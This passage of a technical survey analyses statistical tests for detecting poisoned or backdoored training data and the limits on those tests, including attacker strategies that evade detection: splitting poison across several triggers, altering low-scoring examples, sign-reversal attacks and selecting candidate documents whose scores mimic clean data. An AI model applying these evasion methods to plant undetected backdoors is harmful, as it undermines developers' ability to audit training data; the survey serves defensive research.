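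Whitening with an ordinary covariance estimate erases the signal, because the estimate includes the poisoned examples and whitening then sets the variance to 1 in every direction, including the poisoned one. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) gives an example in which the top direction after such whitening is completely random. In an experiment by Hayase and colleagues with 125 poisoned images carrying three different triggers, the method removed none of them without whitening, 37 with ordinary whitening, and 123 with robust whitening.

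The theory of robust estimation assumes that clean representations are normally distributed and requires a sample size proportional to *d*²/ε². With 4,096 coordinates, 5,000 images are too few, so SPECTRE first reduces the representations to *k* dimensions. No fixed *k* worked for every attack. In the worst case, the method removed none of the poison with *k* = 20 and only 4% with *k* = 100. Hayase and colleagues therefore choose the *k* that gives the highest average score after whitening, which removed at least 87% of the poison in every test.

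They use the same average to find the class under attack, and this method picked the right class whenever the attack's success rate was above 33%. But it picks a class even when the data is clean, so it would need a critical value to serve as a global test.

In its main experiments, SPECTRE reduced the success rate of every pixel and periodic-pattern attack to 0.4% or less. It was less reliable in *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023), which tested poison in distilled datasets, where a few synthetic images replace a large training set. Spectral signatures didn't detect this poison. SPECTRE found it in some datasets but couldn't separate it from the clean images in CIFAR-10. The small number of images may partly explain this, since it makes √(*d*/*n*) large.

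### SCAn's test for two groups

*Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) presents an attack that makes the two groups overlap, and a test that can still separate them.

An ordinary trigger dominates a network's representation of an image. Tang and colleagues put a trigger on 200 traffic signs from a single class (the source class) and gave them the target label. The trained network assigned that label to 55% of signs from all classes and 99% of unrelated images when they carried the trigger. To weaken this dominance, they added "cover" images, which carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. The network then has to learn that the trigger matters only on signs from the source class, so its representation of a poisoned sign depends on the sign as well as the trigger. When cover images made up 0.1% of the data, the attack succeeded on 97% of signs from the source class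 and 12% of others.

Their test, SCAn, assumes that every representation is the sum of a class average and a variation, and that the variation has the same distribution in every class. In face recognition, for instance, people differ in their features but smile and turn their heads in similar ways. SCAn works as follows:

1. Estimate the covariance of the variation from a small set of clean images.
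2. For each class, fit a single normal distribution with that covariance, then a model with two groups that share the covariance but have different averages.
3. Compute J, twice the logarithm of the ratio between the likelihoods of the two-group model and the single-group model.
4. Subtract the median J over all classes, divide by a robust estimate of its spread, and flag any class where the absolute value of the result exceeds 7.39.

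Unlike the deletion methods, this is a real test for each class. The comparison in the last step matters because splitting a class into its two best-fitting groups always gives a positive J, even when the class is clean. The usual chi-squared approximation isn't valid for testing whether a population has one group or two. Instead, SCAn in effect takes its null distribution from the other classes, which requires most of them to be clean.

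In tests on 1,376 poisoned traffic-sign models, SCAn detected 95% of the infected classes while wrongly flagging 0.15% of clean ones. At the same detection rate, an older method that splits each class into two clusters wrongly flagged 78% of clean ones. SCAn needed a set of images presumed clean, but that set could be as small as 0.3% of the dataset, and the method still worked when 17% of the set was poisoned. Tang and colleagues report that spectral signatures also fail against their attack, but they don't give figures.

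The assumption of equal variation suits faces and road signs better than web text, which has no natural classes and contains many harmless subgroups. A class with two harmless subgroups could look exactly like a poisoned one.

In *A BIC-Based Mixture Model Defense Against Data Poisoning Attacks on Classifiers*, Li, Miller and colleagues describe a defence that needs no clean data. They fit several clusters to each class and reassign examples to other classes when this improves a criterion that rewards fit and penalises complexity. They tested the method on mislabelled emails and images, not on backdoors. The complexity penalty makes small clusters hard to find. In their image model, each additional cluster has 1,024 parameters, so a cluster of 50 poisoned images would have to improve the fit by about 100 units of log-likelihood per image, which would require a shared shift of about 14 standard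 deviations.

### Clusters that the analyst can list in advance

Similarity is much more useful when the analyst knows which examples might belong together. *On combinatorial testing problems* (Addario-Berry, Broutin and colleagues, 2009) studies independent scores where the shifted group is one of a known list of sets. If the sets don't overlap, the analyst can add up the scores in each set and look for the largest total. The required shift is then on the order of √((log N)/K), where N is the number of sets and K is the size of each. If any K scores could be the shifted ones, as in the rare-weak model, there is no division by K when poison is rare.

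Suppose a million documents come from a thousand websites with a thousand documents each, and one site is entirely poisoned. By direct calculation, a test that uses the site names needs a shift of 0.15 for 80% power with a 5% false alarm rate, whereas HC+ without the site names needs about 2.0. If 260 million documents are divided into sets of 250 and one set is poisoned, knowing the sets reduces the required shift from 3.8 to 0.4.

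These figures depend on clean scores being independent within each site, which they aren't, since sites differ in style and subject. If the average clean scores of different sites vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, the poisoned site must be shifted by about 0.5 to stand out from a thousand others. That is still much better than 2.0, but an attacker can cancel the improvement by spreading the poison over many sites. Posting it in comments on other people's pages, as in Graf and colleagues' study, would spread it automatically.

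### Comparing every pair

An analyst who has no list of possible clusters can compare examples with one another. Arias-Castro, Bubeck and Lugosi (2012), in *Detecting positive correlations in a multivariate sample*, consider examples that each have several scores. When the number of scores per example is small compared with log *n*, finding rare correlated examples requires a correlation near 1. When the number of scores exceeds a large enough multiple of log *n*, even a single modestly correlated pair can be detectable. With a million examples and 512 independent scores for each, chance correlations rarely exceed about 0.3, so a pair with a much higher correlation would stand out.

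That test requires half a trillion comparisons for a million examples. Its null hypothesis is that all clean examples are uncorrelated, which two news reports about the same event would violate.

A cluster of weakly similar examples is harder to find, partly because searching for it can take too much computing time. In *On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems*, Choi, Patil and Rinaldo (2026) analyse a table with one independent score for every pair of items, where the scores of all pairs inside a hidden group are shifted. For a group of a thousand among a million items, an exhaustive search can detect a shift of roughly 0.03, ignoring slowly growing factors, but it would have to examine more than 10^3,400 possible groups. The best known fast tests need a shift of about 1, and Choi and colleagues show that no fast test can do substantially better if a conjecture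 about computational hardness is true. Similarity scores calculated from representations aren't independent across pairs, so these numbers are only a rough guide to poisoned data.

HC itself can detect a different form of dependence, between two scores of the same example rather than between examples. In *Detection of Sparse Positive Dependence*, Arias-Castro, Huang and Verzelen (2018) give every example two scores, which are independent for clean examples but correlated for a small fraction of others. Neither score is shifted, so applying HC to either one alone doesn't help. But correlated scores tend to be close together, and a version of HC that counts unusually small differences performs as well as the best possible test as the number of examples grows.

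If a thousand examples in a million are affected, the correlation must be about 0.999 for the test to have 80% power, by direct calculation. The test also has the earlier problem that independent scores for a clean document are hard to find. Arias-Castro and colleagues offer a rank-based version for cases where the score distribution is unknown, but they know of no rank test with any power when β is above 3/4.

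Poisoned examples would usually have higher scores as well as correlated ones. Donoho and Jin suggest ranking the examples on each score and comparing the number near the top of both rankings with the number expected if the rankings were unrelated. *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) analyses the detection boundary for such pairs of scores. The higher scores make detection easier. If two scores are independent for clean examples and poisoning raises each by 2 standard deviations, their sum rises by 2.8 of its own standard deviations.

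### What an attacker gives up by varying the poison

An attacker who knows about these tests can use several triggers instead of one. If the poisoned examples fall into *m* equal groups displaced in perpendicular directions, each group adds 1/*m* of the variance that a single trigger would add along its direction, so the shift needed for a visible eigenvalue rises by a factor of √*m*. For the 50 poisoned images, three groups would raise it from 5.7 to 9.8.

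This disguise need not weaken the attack. Hayase and colleagues divided the poisoned images among up to three single-pixel triggers and put all the trigger pixels on each test image. With 500 poisoned images, the attack succeeded 99% of the time with three triggers and 94% with one. The spectral signatures defense left the three-trigger success rate at 97%, while SPECTRE reduced it to zero. Splitting was riskier with only 125 poisoned images. The attack then succeeded 11% of the time with two triggers, although three worked as well as one.

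An attacker needs more poisoned documents if several triggers must work separately. Five unrelated triggers would presumably need about 250 documents each, the number that worked in Souly and colleagues' experiments, so each trigger's group would be as large as the group in a single-trigger attack.

The cover images in Tang and colleagues' attack limit the attacker in a different way, because the finished backdoor works mainly on one source class. They also tried to overwhelm SCAn with many triggers, each aimed at a different class. When they targeted more than half the classes of a large image dataset, the attack's success rate fell from 99% to 58%, and the model's ordinary accuracy fell from 76% to 71%, a drop that a developer would probably notice.

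Varying the poison may also make its scores more independent, which restores HC's usual power. In the million-score example, an attacker who replaced the thousand copies with a thousand unrelated documents would be harder to catch with a cluster test but easier with HC+.

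## Attackers who choose before or after seeing the data

An attacker can also hide poison by choosing which examples to corrupt. If the attacker alters existing documents and can work out their scores, the best ones to alter are those with unusually low scores, because poisoning then raises their scores only to moderately high levels. HC's guarantee assumes that the attacker doesn't choose examples this way.

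### Three kinds of contamination

Statisticians classify attackers by what they know when they choose the corruptions. Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, define three models, in which the attacker corrupts a fraction ε of the examples:

- In Huber contamination, the attacker chooses a distribution for the corrupted points. Each example then comes from that distribution with probability ε, independently of the others.
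- In oblivious contamination, the attacker chooses all the corrupted points together, so they can depend on one another, but has to do so before the clean data exist.
- In adaptive contamination, the attacker sees the clean data, picks the points to corrupt, and replaces them with anything.

All three attackers may know the clean distribution and the analyst's test.

HC's standard model is the special case of Huber contamination in which the corrupted scores are normal with mean μ and standard deviation 1. This is equivalent to picking examples at random and adding μ to their scores. The thousand copies of one document in the previous section fit the oblivious model. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021) write in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* that researchers in security and machine learning commonly use "data poisoning" to mean an adaptive attack, in which the attacker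 adds points after inspecting the sample.

Without further limits, even a Huber attacker could draw the corrupted points from the clean distribution, and no test could detect them. Detection results must therefore assume a minimum amount of change, either in each corrupted score or in total.

### Corruption as a nuisance

Most research comparing these attackers studies tests that have to work despite the corruption. Canonne and colleagues consider normally distributed data in *d* dimensions, whose mean is either zero or at least δ away from zero. The analyst has to tell which, and the attacker corrupts a fraction ε of the sample in both cases.

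Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the analyst needs the larger of √*d*/δ² and *d*ε²/δ⁴ examples against an adaptive attacker. Against an oblivious attacker, the analyst needs the largest of √*d*/δ², *d*ε³/δ⁴, and the smaller of (*d*ε)^(2/3)/δ^(8/3) and *d*ε/δ². With a million dimensions, δ = 0.1 and ε = 1%, these formulas give a million examples for the adaptive attacker and about 215,000 for the oblivious one.

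The difference comes from how the corrupted points line up with the clean ones. The natural test adds up all the data vectors and measures the length of the sum. An oblivious attacker doesn't know which way the sum of the clean vectors will point, and in high dimensions a direction chosen in advance is almost perpendicular to it. An adaptive attacker can align the corrupted points with the clean sum, or against it, which changes the total length much more. Canonne and colleagues show that this advantage remains even if the adaptive attacker can only add points. They conclude that keeping training data secret could partly defend against poisoning.

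The advantage of facing a Huber attacker rather than an adaptive one seems to disappear when the analyst needs a fast test. Canonne and colleagues give one that matches the adaptive rate, and they prove that a large class of fast tests can't do better even against a Huber attacker.

In some other problems, seeing the data helps the attacker less. Estimating the mean of normal data takes about the same number of examples against either attacker. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, study tests that decide between two fixed distributions. They find that, up to a constant factor, the analyst needs no more examples against an adaptive attacker with a budget of ε than against an oblivious one with a budget of 1.01ε. However, *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (2025) shows that some families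 of distributions are learnable when an oblivious attacker adds points but not when an adaptive one does.

None of this determines how well an adaptive attacker can avoid detection, because the corruption is present under both hypotheses. *Efficient Robust Constrained Signal Detection via Kolmogorov Width Approximations* (Li and Neykov, 2026) requires a valid test to keep its false alarm rate low whatever the attacker does to data that contain no signal. A test that raised an alarm because of the tampering would break that rule, but a poison detector has to raise an alarm for that reason. In mean testing, a larger corruption budget can only help the attacker, whereas in poison detection, an attacker who has to corrupt more examples is easier to detect.

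*Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (Managoli, Sahasranand and Prabhakaran, 2025) studies an intermediate problem. The test decides between two distributions or abstains, but abstaining counts as an error if nobody has tampered with the data. Abstention therefore works like an alarm, although the test doesn't have to abstain on tampered data if it can still give the right answer.

### Shifting scores without a trace

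In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Random Samples*, Smirnov (2024) asks whether an analyst can detect corruption by an attacker who has seen the clean data. These data are *n* independent standard normal scores. The attacker can raise or lower each score by a fixed amount *a*, or leave it unchanged. The analyst knows *a*, and the attacker knows the test.

Counting scores in bins limits how many an attacker can alter undetected. The bins have width *a*, are centred on 0, ±*a*, ±2*a* and so on, and alternate between even and odd, with an even bin around zero. Raising or lowering a score by *a* always moves it from an even bin to an odd one or the reverse. For *a* = 4, the central bin runs from −2 to 2, and only 4.55% of clean scores lie in odd bins. To keep that share unchanged, the attacker has to move as many scores out of odd bins as into them. At most 4.55% can move out, so the attacker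 can alter at most about 9.1% of the scores undetected by this count.

Smirnov writes G(*a*) for the share of clean scores in even bins minus the share in odd bins:

G(*a*) = (4/π) × (e^(−π²/(2*a*²)) − e^(−9π²/(2*a*²))/3 + e^(−25π²/(2*a*²))/5 − …)

An attacker who alters more than a fraction 1 − G(*a*) of the scores is detectable when *n* is large. Smirnov also proves that an attacker can alter nearly that fraction without any test detecting it.

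| Size of each shift, *a* | G(*a*) | Share the attacker can alter undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 99% |
| 2 | 0.371 | 63% |
| 3 | 0.733 | 27% |
| 4 | 0.909 | 9.1% |
| 6 | 0.995 | 0.54% |
| 7 | 0.999 | 0.09% |

The undetectable attack moves each score at random, with probabilities that depend on its value. For *a* = 4, it moves every score outside the range from −2 to 2, nearly always inwards, and moves an equal number of inner scores outwards to replace them. Smirnov chooses the probabilities so that, for any *x*, as many scores move from *x* to *x* + *a* as from *x* + *a* to *x*. The resulting scores are still independent and standard normal, so no test can distinguish them from clean data, even if the analyst knows the attacker's method, and the attacker gains nothing by knowing the analyst's test. An attacker who wants to alter fewer scores can apply the same method to a random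 part of the data.

Smirnov also considers an attacker who has to alter every score. With a million scores, the largest undetectable shift is roughly 0.6, according to the theory. If the attacker had to choose the direction of each shift before seeing the data, much smaller shifts, on the order of *n*^(−1/4), or 0.03, would be detectable from the sum of the squared scores.

### A limit on the total change

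*Can We Spot a Fake?* (Mendelson, Paouris and Vershynin, 2024) lets the attacker change scores by different amounts. The attacker sees the data and alters at most *s* scores, and the total size of the changes (the square root of the sum of their squares) must be at least R. The detection threshold for R is of order √(*s* log(e*n*/*s*)), or more precisely, about twice the total size of the *s* scores farthest from zero in clean data.

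The proximity test raises an alarm if the *s* scores farthest from zero have a total size of R/2 or more. Suppose R is above the threshold, so this total almost never reaches R/2 in clean data. Outside those rare cases, the original scores at the altered positions also had a total size below R/2. The attacker changed them by a total of at least R, so by the triangle inequality the altered scores have a total size of more than R/2, and the test raises an alarm.

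Below the threshold, the attacker reverses the signs of the *s* scores farthest from zero. Changing *x* to −*x* moves it by 2|*x*|, so the total change is twice the sum of those scores' absolute values, which is at least R. The altered scores have the same distribution as clean ones because the normal distribution is symmetric. Given the absolute values of the clean scores, their signs are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. The attacker uses only the absolute values to choose which signs to reverse, so this remains true after the attack.

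In the rare-weak model, this threshold is the boundary r = 4β. The *s* scores farthest from zero mostly have absolute values of about √(2 log(*n*/*s*)), so reversing their signs shifts each by about μ = 2√(2 log(*n*/*s*)). Since *n*/*s* = *n*^β, this gives μ² = 8β log *n*, which equals the model's μ² = 2r log *n* when r = 4β.

Smirnov's formula leads to the same boundary. For large *a*, the undetectable share 1 − G(*a*) is close to 4P(Z > *a*/2), where Z is a standard normal variable. Setting this equal to *s*/*n* gives r = 4β in the limit. When the attacker doesn't look at the scores, r above β is enough to produce a mostly correct list of the poisoned examples. An attacker who looks, and can shift scores in both directions, can therefore prevent even detection until the shift is twice what that list requires.

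Mendelson and colleagues extend both halves of their result beyond normally distributed data. A version of the proximity test works for any distribution, with a looser guarantee. The sign-reversal attack needs scores that are independent, symmetric about zero and bounded.

### A conjecture that failed

Mendelson and colleagues prove that the sign-reversal attack is optimal for "highly symmetric" sets of permitted changes. If such a set includes one change, it also includes every other change to the same scores whose total size is at least as large.

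Without this symmetry, their formula can greatly overestimate how much an attacker can hide. Suppose the total change has size R but must move the first score up or down by R/2. The formula gives a detection threshold of about √*n* for R, but an analyst who looks only at the first score can detect the change once R is a large enough constant.

Mendelson and colleagues proposed the focused width to handle such cases. It measures how far clean data vary along the best list of directions in which every permitted change would show up clearly. They proved that changes well above the focused width are detectable, and conjectured that it is the true threshold, up to a constant factor, whenever the attacker can reverse any permitted change.

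Huang (2026), in *Focused Width in Adversarial Fake Detection*, disproved the conjecture. In Huang's main example, the attacker has to shift every score by *a*, up or down. The focused width gives a constant threshold for *a*, about 0.8. Huang's test adds up cos(π*x*/*a*) over all scores *x*. Shifting a score by *a* in either direction reverses the sign of its cosine, so the attack reverses the sign of the whole sum. On clean data the average cosine is e^(−π²/(2*a*²)), which is positive, and a negative sum therefore reveals the attack. This works for *a* down to the order of 1/√(log *n*), which falls far below 0.8 as *n* grows.

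For normal data, the difference emerges very slowly as the number of scores grows. With a million scores and error rates of at most 10%, Huang's bound guarantees detection only for *a* above 0.90, a threshold still larger than the focused width. The difference is much greater for the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails than the normal. For Laplace data the focused width is 0.71, but with a million scores the cosine test detects shifts of about 0.10.

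The earlier theorem for highly symmetric sets still holds, because those sets let the attacker enlarge any change, whereas the cosine test works only for shifts of an exact size. Huang suggests there may be no single method for detecting adversarial changes. An analyst must therefore work out the threshold separately for each restriction on the attacker.

### When every altered score rises

For poison detection, the most important restriction on the attacker is that altered scores can only go up. Reversing the largest scores lowers about half of them, which an attacker can't do if poisoning always makes a document look more suspicious. In the case closest to HC's model, the attacker sees the clean scores, chooses *s* of them, and raises each by μ. This set of changes isn't highly symmetric, so the theorem of Mendelson and colleagues doesn't apply. The boundary below comes from a direct calculation,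 not a published theorem.

A simple test works whichever scores the attacker chooses:

1. Divide each score X by μ and round to the nearest whole number, which is floor(X/μ + 1/2).
2. Add up the rounded values.
3. Raise an alarm if the sum is too high.

Adding μ to a score raises its rounded value by exactly 1, so the attack raises the sum by *s*. On clean data, a score between −μ/2 and μ/2 rounds to zero, and nearly all others round to 1 or −1. The sum therefore has mean zero and a standard deviation of about √(2*n* × P(Z > μ/2)). The test succeeds when *s* is much larger than this standard deviation.

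Ignoring slowly growing factors, P(Z > μ/2) is *n*^(−r/4), so the standard deviation is *n*^((1−r/4)/2). The number of poisoned examples, *n*^(1−β), is larger than this standard deviation when r exceeds 8β − 4.

To show that no test can do better, we consider an attacker who moves scores from around −μ/2 and below to around μ/2 and above. The attacker alters each score *x* independently with probability κ/(1 + e^(μ(*x* + μ/2))), where the constant κ makes the expected number of alterations equal to *s*. The attacker alters scores well below −μ/2 with probability about κ, and those well above it with probability close to zero. Most of the scores that move start close to −μ/2, because the normal distribution has few values much lower than that.

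The altered scores are independent draws from a new distribution, with slightly fewer low values and slightly more high ones than the clean distribution. The chi-square distance between the two is the average squared relative difference in density. If *n* times this distance is close to zero, no test can distinguish *n* altered scores from *n* clean ones. Here this product is at most *s*²/(*n*H), where H is between P(Z > μ/2) and twice that probability. The attack is therefore undetectable when *s* is much smaller than √(*n* × P(Z > μ/2)). The rounding test stops working at the same threshold, apart from a constant factor, so the boundary is r = 8β − 4.

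For β between 1/2 and 3/4, HC's boundary against an attacker who doesn't look at the data is r = β − 1/2. The new boundary is eight times as high, so the shift has to be √8, or about 2.8, times as large. For rarer poison, the ratio between the boundaries falls, approaching 4 as β approaches 1. In that limit, the new boundary meets the line r = 4β, so the attacker no longer gains from being able to lower scores as well as raise them.

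The next table applies the three boundaries to 50 poisoned images among 50,000, where β is 0.64. The last column gives the shift at which a test suited to that row has 80% power with a 5% false alarm rate. The first row uses HC+, the second uses the rounding test, and the third uses a count of scores in odd bins.

| Attacker | Boundary | Shift at the boundary | Shift by direct calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
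| Chooses without seeing the scores, all shifts upward | r = β − 1/2 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| Sees the scores, all shifts upward | r = 8β − 4 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Sees the scores, shifts in either direction | r = 4β | 7.4 | 7.1 |

The rounding test is close to the best possible in the second row. Even an analyst who knew the attacker's method would need a shift of about 5.1 to get the same power against the attack just described. For 250 altered documents among 260 million, direct calculation gives corresponding shifts of 3.8, 8.2 and 10.1.

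HC does worse than the rounding test against this attacker. HC detects only an excess of high scores, so the attacker can shift the 50 lowest scores, which keeps them as low as possible after the shift. HC+ then needs a shift of about 6.4 instead of 5.3. In the limit, HC's boundary against such an attacker is r = (√β + √(2β − 1))², which is higher than 8β − 4 for every β from 1/2 up to 1. HC is therefore no longer optimal, and it loses much of its power. HC doesn't check for gaps in the scores, but an analyst could catch this particular attack by noticing that the lowest scores were missing.

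The attacker's choice of which scores to raise doesn't affect the plain average either, since raising *s* scores by μ always raises their sum by *s*μ. But with 50 poisoned images, the average needs a shift of 11, because scores near zero add a lot of noise. The rounding test works better because it sets those scores to zero. With 500 poisoned images, the average needs a shift of only 1.1, whether or not the attacker has seen the data. An attacker who raises scores therefore benefits from seeing them only when the poison is rare, which is also when HC is supposed to be most useful.

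Unlike HC, the rounding test requires the analyst to choose μ. A low guess is safe, because a shift larger than μ still raises the rounded value by at least 1. But a low guess also leaves more clean scores outside the range that rounds to zero, so the sum is noisier.

### Choosing examples or coordinating them

Unlike the attacker in HC's model, an adaptive attacker can select examples by their individual scores and coordinate the changes across the whole dataset. In this problem, selection accounts for the entire change in the boundary.

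In the attack that reaches the boundary r = 8β − 4, the attacker decides whether to alter each score without using the others. The rounding test succeeds above this boundary however the attacker coordinates the changes, so coordination can't raise the boundary. Smirnov's undetectable attack also treats each score separately.

In this model, seeing the data doesn't help an attacker who can't choose which examples to alter. Suppose the attacker knows every score but can alter only *s* randomly chosen examples, raising each one's score by μ. The altered scores are normal with mean μ, as in HC's model, so HC's usual boundary applies. Managoli and colleagues find something similar in their problem with abstention: when the points the attacker can replace are chosen at random, an attacker who has seen all the data can't slow the rate at which errors vanish any more than one who has seen none.

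An attacker may be able to select examples effectively with access to only part of the dataset. In the example with 50 images, when the shift is 5.1, the attack alters only about one in eight of the lowest scores, so an attacker who could alter images only within a random eighth of the dataset could still carry out the whole attack. For the 250 documents, access to a random fortieth of the dataset would be enough. By contrast, an attacker who posts comments on random web pages, as in Graf and colleagues' study, doesn't select pages by their scores.

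Some theoretical papers use "oblivious" more broadly, to include attackers who select scores by their value. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) defines an oblivious attacker as one who must decide in advance how to treat each possible value but may treat different values differently, using a rule such as "raise a tenth of the scores below −2.6". The attack that reaches r = 8β − 4 is oblivious under this definition, but it is adaptive under Canonne and colleagues' definition because the attacker has to see a score before deciding whether to alter it.

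Blanc and Valiant prove that, under their definition, an adaptive attacker has no great advantage over an oblivious one. Any procedure that works on *n* examples against the oblivious attacker also works against the adaptive one if the analyst collects a much larger sample and runs the procedure on *n* examples drawn from it at random. Blanc and colleagues had earlier proved this for attackers who only add points.

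Blanc and colleagues describe a test that accepts a set of coin tosses only if the number of heads is a multiple of 100. An adaptive attacker can control the result by coordinating changes to a few tosses, but an oblivious attacker, who can't see the tosses, has almost no influence. In Blanc and Valiant's example, an adaptive attacker who can change half of the tosses turns them all into heads or all into tails, whichever requires fewer changes. No single rule fixed in advance produces this mixture of outcomes, but choosing at random between two rules does. Blanc and Valiant prove that, after random sampling, every adaptive attack is close to a random choice among oblivious ones.

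Random sampling isn't a practical defence against rare poison. The larger sample in Blanc and Valiant's theorem grows as *n*⁴, which for 50,000 images is about 6 × 10^18. The theorem also assumes that the attacker corrupts a fixed fraction of the data. If 250 of 260 million documents are poisoned, a random 1% sample would contain only two or three of them. We can infer little from the equivalence about a boundary in terms of β, because β measures rarity in powers of *n* and the equivalence allows the sample size to grow from *n* to *n*⁴.

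### What the attacker needs to know

These boundaries apply to an attacker who can compute the analyst's scores. Suppose the attacker has only a substitute model, whose scores correlate at 0.5 with the analyst's. The 50 images that score lowest on the substitute average −3.4 there, but only −1.7 on the analyst's model. A shift of 5.3 raises their average on the analyst's model to 3.6, so about 25 of them score above 3.6, along with only about eight clean images. HC+ would easily detect this excess of high scores. Keeping the scoring model secret could therefore protect the defender even when the training data are public. It would help less if different models gave similar scores, which is likely when the score is a loss.

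The calculations also assume that clean scores are independent and normal, and that the analyst knows their distribution. Misjudging the spread matters less for the rounding test than for HC, because the numbers of scores that round to 1 and −1 change equally and the sum still averages zero. An error in the mean is more serious. With 50,000 images and μ = 5.3, assuming a mean that is too low by 0.04 raises the sum by about as much as 50 poisoned images do. A long upper tail would also distort the rounding test, as it does the sign test. Smirnov's method and the sign reversal rely on the symmetry of the normal distribution, so they would leave traces in skewed scores.

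Real alterations may not raise every score by the same amount, either. If an attacker replaces most of a predictable document with random tokens, the document's new loss hardly depends on the original text, so starting with a low-scoring document would gain the attacker little. Selection works best when the alteration is small compared with the rest of the document, because the new score then still reflects the old one.

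Comparing each document's score with that of an older copy still works against selection, because the change is μ wherever the attacker started.

Finally, the boundaries apply only to altered examples. The attacks in this section move scores from one part of the distribution to another, but an inserted example has no earlier score to shift from. An attacker who inserts poison can instead try to write examples whose scores look clean from the start.

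## What forces a working poison to look different

Every boundary so far assumes that poisoning raises an example's score by at least some amount μ. If an attacker can insert examples whose scores are independent draws from the clean distribution, a test with a 5% false alarm rate raises an alarm only 5% of the time, however much of the data is poisoned.

Poisoned scores can escape detection without matching the clean scores exactly. Let D be the chi-square distance between the distributions of poisoned and clean scores. With *s* poisoned examples among *n*, no test has much power unless D is at least of the order of *n*/*s*². This ratio is 20 for 50 poisoned images among 50,000, and 4,160 for 250 poisoned documents among 260 million. For normal scores shifted by μ, D is e^(μ²) − 1, which gives the first branch of HC's boundary again.

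An attacker can stay far below the threshold of 4,160. Suppose the attacker writes many candidate documents, scores them, and keeps a selection whose scores are distributed like the top tenth of clean scores. D is then only 9, and a test with a 5% false alarm rate has at most 7.3% power. If the candidates' scores are shifted by 4, which HC+ would normally detect, the attacker needs about 177 candidates for each document kept, or 44,000 in total, which a program could write. These figures are direct calculations that assume the attacker can compute the analyst's scores and that low-scoring candidates poison the model as well as the others do.

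The second assumption is the important one. For example, a document with fewer random tokens would have a lower loss but might teach the model less. HC can have a guarantee only if an example's effect on the model is linked to its score.

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) proves, for whole examples, that no poisoned item can be exchangeable with clean data, meaning that swapping it with clean items would change the joint distribution of the dataset. The proof still allows a poisoned item, taken alone, to have the same distribution as a clean one. The result also doesn't carry over to scores, because a score reduces each example to one number, and two very different documents can have the same loss. The paper's practical test needs some clean data, and how much is an open question.

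Control engineers face a similar problem when they design a controller directly from recorded measurements. *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (2026) proves that if an attacker can change unprotected measurements arbitrarily, any detector that accepts some untouched dataset also accepts some poisoned one. Even if the attacker can change only a limited number of measurement channels, the analyst still needs a further assumption, such as a long enough stretch of data without an attack.

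### Triggers as ordinary features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that triggers can be indistinguishable from natural features of the data. They pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large image collection, and left the labels unchanged, so each poisoned picture was a plausible picture of a cat in a hat. The trained model was then more likely to classify pictures of other things as cats if they contained a hat. Clean data can also contain triggers. For example, adding a tennis ball to a picture of a fish can make a classifier trained on unmodified ImageNet label the picture "tennis ball".

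Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence has to assume something about the clean data or the attack. They support this with examples rather than a theorem, but the examples are hard to answer without restricting what counts as a trigger.

Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define strength using models trained on random subsets of the data. Let g(k) be the models' average output on examples with a given feature when the training subset contains k other examples with that feature. The feature's strength at k is g(k + 1) − g(k), the effect of adding one more example with the feature. A working backdoor has a small g(0) and a large g(s), so its strength must be large for some k in between.

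This reasoning doesn't show that the strength is large at the k where the defender measures it. In one experiment, 5% of the training images were poisoned, so a random half of the data contained about 1,250 poisoned images. Adding another made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero, and it separated poisoned from clean images with an AUROC of only 0.61. With random subsets containing 30% of the data, the AUROC rose to 0.99.

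A clean feature could also be stronger than the trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that such a feature would make a better backdoor, so a defence would have no reason to single out the trigger. This is a reasonable point about definitions, but it doesn't help a developer whose model has the weaker backdoor.

Their detection method has three steps:

1. Train many models on random subsets, and fit a linear formula that predicts the output on each example from the training examples included. The coefficients measure each training example's influence on that output.
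2. Estimate the strength of any group of examples as the average influence of its members on one another, minus the average influence of non-members on them.
3. Search for the group of *s* examples with the greatest strength.

The search provably returns exactly the poisoned examples if the trigger's strength exceeds that of every other feature with the same number of examples by more than 2*s*C√ε*n*^(1/4). Here ε bounds the mean squared error of the linear formulas, and C is an unspecified constant. For 750 poisoned images among 50,000, the gap in strength must be about 22,000C times the root-mean-square error. This demanding condition is sufficient but not necessary.

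An exact search is also too slow, so Khaddaj and colleagues run an approximate search from many random starting points and score each image by how often it appears in the results. They trained 100,000 models for each of eight attacks on CIFAR-10. Before they removed any images, accuracy on images with the trigger ranged from 11% to 76% across the attacks. After they deleted the highest-scoring 10% of images (20% in one case) and retrained, it ranged from 83% to 85%.

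The theorem concerns the total strength of a group, so it doesn't give a shift for Higher Criticism (HC). The search returns an answer even when the data are clean, just as SPECTRE still chooses a class.

### Poison that contradicts the true labels

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, model a learner that picks a classifier from a given family to fit all the training data. A true rule determines each input's correct label, the trigger never changes that label, and the attacker inserts triggered examples with the wrong label. A backdoor is possible exactly when the family has spare capacity, meaning that some classifier in it agrees with the true rule on clean data with probability 1 but gives triggered inputs the attacker's label. The number of poisoned examples that suffices depends on the family's complexity and the desired success rate, but not on the amount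 of clean data, which fits the nearly constant counts that Souly and colleagues found.

Every poisoned example in this model has a wrong label, which no clean example has, so an analyst who knew the true rule could recognise all of them. Without the rule, the poison may look ordinary, because its inputs can be close to clean ones. In one of Manoj and Blum's examples, clean inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the classifiers can switch labels more often than the true rule does. The attacker can then place the backdoor at a single point in the middle of the clean data, where a score based on distance would not detect it.

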